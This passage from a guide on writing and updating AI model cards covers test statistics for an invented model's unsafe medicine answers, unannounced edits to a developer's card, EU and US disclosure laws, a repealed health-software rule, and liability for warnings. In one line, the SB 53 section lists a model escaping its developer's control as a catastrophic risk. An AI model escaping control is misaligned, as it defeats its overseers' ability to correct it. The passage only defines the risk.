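The model may not even have improved. Suppose the company wrote 400 new questions for the second test. If both versions had the same true rate, the chance of a difference at least this large would be about 7% by Fisher's exact test, which OpenAI used for its forecasts. The difference would count as a real change under OpenAI's 10% standard but not under the more common 5% standard.

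Testing both models on the same 400 questions gives stronger evidence. Suppose the new model's 4 unsafe answers were all to questions that the old model also answered unsafely. Then 8 questions changed from unsafe to safe, and none changed the other way. If retraining had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of all 8 going the same way would be 2 in 256, or about 0.8%.

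However, the staff knew which 12 of the old questions had produced failures, and they may have fixed those failures without fixing similar ones that the test missed. The company should therefore run both tests, using the old questions to check whether the repair worked on the known failures and the new ones to get a fairer rate for the card.

Assuming the 4 failures came from a new set, the company could write:

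> Version 2 gave unsafe answers to 4 of 400 new questions about medicines (1.0%, 95% interval 0.4% to 2.5%), including 3 of the 100 about children. Version 1 gave unsafe answers to 12 of 400 questions (3.0%) in an earlier test. We asked the questions in English, one at a time, with no system prompt or filter, and a pharmacist judged the answers. A pharmacist or doctor should still check doses before patients or parents see them.

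The changelog entry needs only a date and two sentences: "Added results for version 2 to the limitations section. The advice to check doses has not changed." The second sentence is worth including because a reader who sees that the rate has fallen may assume the advice was dropped.

If the company had added a filter without changing the model, the 1.0% figure would apply only to people who use the filter, and the card should keep the 3.0% figure beside it for everyone else.

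### Silent edits and lost versions

A silent edit is a change to a card with no entry in the changelog. Most are probably harmless, such as a corrected comma. But readers can't tell which ones are harmless, and once they discover a serious one, they have reason to doubt the rest of the card.

The only reliable way to find an unannounced edit is to compare copies of the card. Hugging Face's version history makes this easy for open models hosted there, and users can also propose corrections. A hosted model's card is usually a web page or PDF that the developer can replace without leaving a record of the change.

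Anthropic hosts a PDF of the June 11 version of the Fable 5 card at a different address from the June 25 version. But the card's usual web address leads to a single PDF, and the changelog doesn't link to earlier versions. Readers without the old address have to rely on a search engine or an outside copy.

Outside copies helped in the Fable 5 case, but each had limits. Willison preserved the passage about the hidden safeguard because it was surprising. Few people would think to quote a footnote about alignment properties or the word "further" before they knew Anthropic would remove it. The archive with the June 11 text has the whole summary, so anyone can check the change from "low" to "very low". A text copy is easy to compare by computer, but it loses the charts, and readers have to trust whoever made the copy.

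Bike4Mind kept the complete PDF privately because the 26-megabyte file was too large for the system it uses to track changes. Bike4Mind directs other people to Anthropic's page for a copy, but that page may link to a different version by the time they visit.

Developers could solve most of this in an hour. They could list every version on the card's web page, with a link to each and the dates when it was current. A plain-text copy of each version would let readers compare them automatically. Developers could also publish a checksum, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters it, so readers could confirm that an outside copy is genuine.

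Old versions of a card may mislead people who find them through a search, but a notice on the first page with a link to the current version would address this without removing them. The case for removal is stronger when a version reveals private information or helps people misuse the model. Even then, the developer can still keep an entry in the list of versions, with the date and reason for its removal.

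In the meantime, a hospital or company that chooses a model because of its card should save a copy that day and record which version of the model it tested. When the developer announces an update, staff can compare the new card with their copy, starting with the warnings that affected their decision. Anyone quoting a card should also give the date of the version, because quoting "low" from the Fable 5 summary was accurate on June 24 but not the next day.

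## Legal duties to publish and update warnings

No law requires most developers to publish a model card. The laws that require documentation mainly cover large general-purpose models and often omit the faults that ordinary users are most likely to encounter, such as bad medical advice or insults. The table shows the law as of December 5, 2026.

| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US federal purchasing memorandum |
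|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in force? | Yes, since August 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 | Not until January 1, 2027 | Yes, until December 2027 |
| Must the developer state intended uses? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agencies request a usage policy |
| Must the developer state limitations? | Yes, in general terms | Only catastrophic risks, and only if the developer is large | Much the same as California | No fixed list |
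| Must the document be public? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| What triggers an update? | Anything that makes the document out of date | A new or "substantially modified" model | The same as California | Whatever the contract requires |
| What can follow from a false or missing statement? | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A fine of up to $1 million per violation for large developers | State fines | Loss of the contract |

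### The EU's documents for regulators and developers

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 53 requires anyone who offers such a model in the EU to keep two documents up to date. One describes the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and regulators can request it. The other is for companies that build the model into their own products. The only document that the article requires developers to publish is a summary of the training data. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, left these duties unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 27.

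The document for downstream developers must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the document's minimum contents, including intended tasks, usage policies, the licence, file formats and training data, but it has no entry for limitations. A model developer could therefore complete every item in the annex without mentioning any faults, and arguably still break the law. The safest course is to add a limitations section with test results.

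Regulators get more detail about the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk." *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires their developers to provide evaluation results, explain how they looked for limitations, and describe any red-teaming.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that includes a form for meeting these duties. The Model Documentation Form lists the items from both annexes and marks which ones go to regulators and which to downstream developers. Companies that sign this part of the code agree to update the form when the facts change, keep old versions for ten years, and answer downstream developers' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. Signatories don't have to show the old forms to the public, so the ten-year rule doesn't make up for the lost versions of system cards.

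For models with systemic risk, the code adds a Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer sends to the Commission's AI Office before release. The developer has to update it when something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident or a failed safeguard. A developer's most capable models generally need a new report every six months even without such an event. This list of triggers is much more useful to a drafter than the Act's general duty to stay up to date, and a developer that hasn't signed the code could reasonably adopt it. The developer publishes a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

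Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission gained the power to fine developers only a year later, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is therefore not yet known how strictly the Commission will interpret the duty to explain limitations.

A developer who releases a model under a free and open licence, and publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use, doesn't need either document unless the model poses systemic risk. Users of open models often need warnings most. Article 53 doesn't cover narrow models at all. The Commission's guidelines give speech transcription as an example, so the Act's model documentation rules wouldn't have required OpenAI to disclose that Whisper can output words nobody said.

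Under the guidelines, a developer who fine-tunes another company's model takes on the duties only after using more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original, and then has to document only the changes. Hardly any fine-tuned model on Hugging Face would meet that threshold.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which few companies outside the leading laboratories have done. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an old one, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The report gives the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions on use, and a way for users to contact the company.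 Developers can include this information in a system card.

These items cover prohibited uses, but not uses for which the model is unsuited or untested. A laboratory could comply by writing "general assistance" and linking to its usage policy, even if its tests had shown that the model was dangerous to use in a pharmacy.

Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning events on the scale of a biological attack, a major cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Many system cards already include far more than the law requires. The company in the earlier example, whose model gave unsafe doses for children, would have nothing to report even if its model were large enough for the law to apply.

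SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the duty applies before "releasing or modifying" a model, which makes it sound broader than it is. When Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible in June, it could have argued that it had changed only a safeguard, not the model. The law requires the report by the day of release, so a delay like the 24 days before OpenAI's 2025 addendum on people in distress would now break the law if the update counted as a substantial modification. Even then, the report wouldn't have to mention mental health.

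Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption would probably cover a mistake like the wrong risk rating in Anthropic's June summary. The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The maximum fine of $1 million per violation applies only to large developers and is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

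The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that all frontier developers must publish a transparency report, including those below the revenue threshold. But the law sets no fine for smaller developers that fail to publish one. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch", which fairly describes its effect on warnings.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same trigger as in California (a new or substantially modified model) and the same deadline (before or at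 the same time as release).

A laboratory that already complies in California can therefore use much the same report in New York from January 1. It should still watch for rules from the state's Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make them under the act and could define "substantial modification." When the governor signed the original act, her office announced maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

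### What federal agencies request

The US government has no general law requiring model cards, but it can ask for them as a customer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office dated December 11, 2025, tells agencies what to request when they buy a language model:

- the acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
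- tutorials, guides or other help for users
- a way to report answers that break the memorandum's principles

The principles are that a model should be truthful and politically neutral. They come from a July 2025 executive order against "woke" AI, so the memorandum deals mostly with bias and only secondarily with harmful output. The memorandum notes that cards often include "identified risks and mitigations". It doesn't specify which risks a vendor must cover or how well the vendor must have tested for them, so a card full of boilerplate could satisfy the minimum request.

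Agencies can ask for more if they need it, including the vendor's bias tests and methods, its red-teaming, and the instructions in its system prompt. They can also ask a reseller what filters or training it has added. The answers could provide explanations that public cards lack. For example, a federal buyer could ask xAI which political direction Grok 4 Fast was biased in and how the company measured the bias.

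The memorandum's duty to update is weak. A footnote says agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components to the model. An agency that wants to be told when the model's behaviour changes should require this in the contract, with a deadline. The documents go to the agency, and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them.

The memorandum tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The label also matters under the False Claims Act, because a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment can owe three times the government's loss. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label doesn't by itself prove that a false statement is material. Whether a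 misleading model card could support a claim under the Act is untested.

The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free, open-source licence. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### The health software rule and its repeal

The US government had a much more detailed requirement for health software but has just removed it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all hospitals use certified systems. From January 2025, a developer whose certified system included a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to show users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these facts included who paid for the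 tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, and how well it performed.

This addressed the drafter's questions better than any of the laws above. Developers had to state a tool's intended uses and limitations, keep that information current, and manage the tool's risks. People using the tool could see the stated uses and limitations.

ONC proposed removing the requirement in December 2025, less than a year after it took effect. The California Department of Justice (2026) quotes ONC's reasons in a letter opposing the change. ONC argued that clinicians lacked the time and training to use the information, and that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at it. It also said that no research had shown a benefit, competitors outside the certification programme didn't face the same rule, and removing the rule would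 encourage innovation.

California replied that hospitals did want the information. Its inquiry, which began in 2022, had found that hospitals often couldn't see how a tool worked and relied on the vendor's word that it was unbiased. California's letter also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. The survey is weaker evidence because the coalition promotes model cards.

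ONC was probably right that few clinicians opened the cards while treating patients. But a doctor on a night shift can't replace the hospital's sepsis alert; as some public comments pointed out, that decision belongs to the committee that buys it. ONC could have moved the information to where the committee would find it.

The lack of research is weak evidence after less than a year. California's side also lacked evidence, since the letter gives no example of a card that prevented harm, though its best example suggests how one might. Hospitals used an algorithm that gave Black patients less access to extra care because it treated past spending as a measure of medical need. A card that disclosed this could have prompted a buyer to ask which patients spend less on care for reasons other than good health.

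ONC had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), but the final rule, issued on October 26, 2026, removed 14. ONC still removed the model card requirement as planned, although most comments on that part opposed doing so. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also removes the duties to manage risks and keep the information up to date. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

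The change takes effect on December 28. ONC says the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But Nonalgorithmic argues that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review, and advises hospitals to sign contracts that require vendors to supply the 31 facts at purchase and with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.

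### How liability affects the wording

In most US states, a person harmed by a product can also sue its maker for failing to warn of a danger the maker knew about or should have known about. A clear warning is therefore a defence for developers, though it may not excuse a design they could easily have made safer.

No published ruling appears to have depended on the warnings in a model card. The closest cases concern notices in finished products. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong. The same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed a failure-to-warn claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed over the death of a teenager. The parties settled before trial,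 so the case didn't establish what an adequate warning would have been.

The Georgia ruling is encouraging for developers who use general disclaimers, but it was a defamation case, and the journalist had seen the warning and didn't believe the story. A patient injured by an invented line in a medical record would be in a very different position. OpenAI could argue that it had warned Nabla, which knew of the fault, and that Nabla was responsible for warning clinics. Courts sometimes accept this defence when a supplier sells to an expert buyer, but they have not yet tested it for a model that anyone can download.

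A warning can also be used against the developer as proof that it knew about the fault. Suppose the invented medicine company publishes its finding of 9 unsafe answers to 100 questions about children. A parent whose child is later harmed can cite the card in court. The company can reply that it told people, which puts it in a far better position than if it had kept the result private. Lawyers can usually obtain private files in a lawsuit, so leaving the result out of the card would not hide it for long.

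If a developer adds a warning after someone is injured, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents the injured person from using the new warning to prove that the old one was inadequate. The rule doesn't protect the developer against claims from people injured after the change, but they at least had a chance to read the new warning. Fear of litigation is therefore a poor reason to delay a correction.

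The incentive not to test at all is harder to remove. A company that never asks its model about children's doses has no damaging result to disclose. The law partly addresses this by holding makers responsible for dangers they should have known about. But courts have issued so few rulings on language models that nobody can be sure how much testing they would expect.

Publishing exact figures can also create legal risk. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general considered this figure probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. A company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no failures to support that rate. A developer can avoid this problem by giving the number of tests and the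 method beside the rate. The settlement also required Pieces to tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knew of or could reasonably discover, which is in effect a legal duty to write a limitations section.

A lawyer who worries about omissions will want to add every conceivable risk, because adding a line takes almost no effort and a missing one could become the centre of a lawsuit. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski criticised this incentive in a 1990 law review article, *Doctrinal Collapse in Products Liability*, arguing that courts paid too little attention to the drawbacks of excessive warnings. The incentive can lead to very long lists, as it has with medicines. Researchers found in 2011 that the average US drug label listed about 70 side effects.

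Some courts consider the drawbacks of adding warnings. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a construction worker who was burned in a propane fire argued that the labels on the gas cylinders should have covered more dangers. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that each added warning weakens the others.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. According to its introductory text, a maker can't avoid liability just by listing every possible side effect. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it will mostly affect companies.

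A drafter can satisfy a cautious lawyer and still keep the important warnings easy to find. The faults that testers found should come first, each with its rate and advice, and untested risks can follow under a separate heading. If the lawyer wants to replace "9 of 100 questions about doses for children" with "may produce inaccurate information", the drafter should ask which version the company would rather defend in court if a child were hurt.
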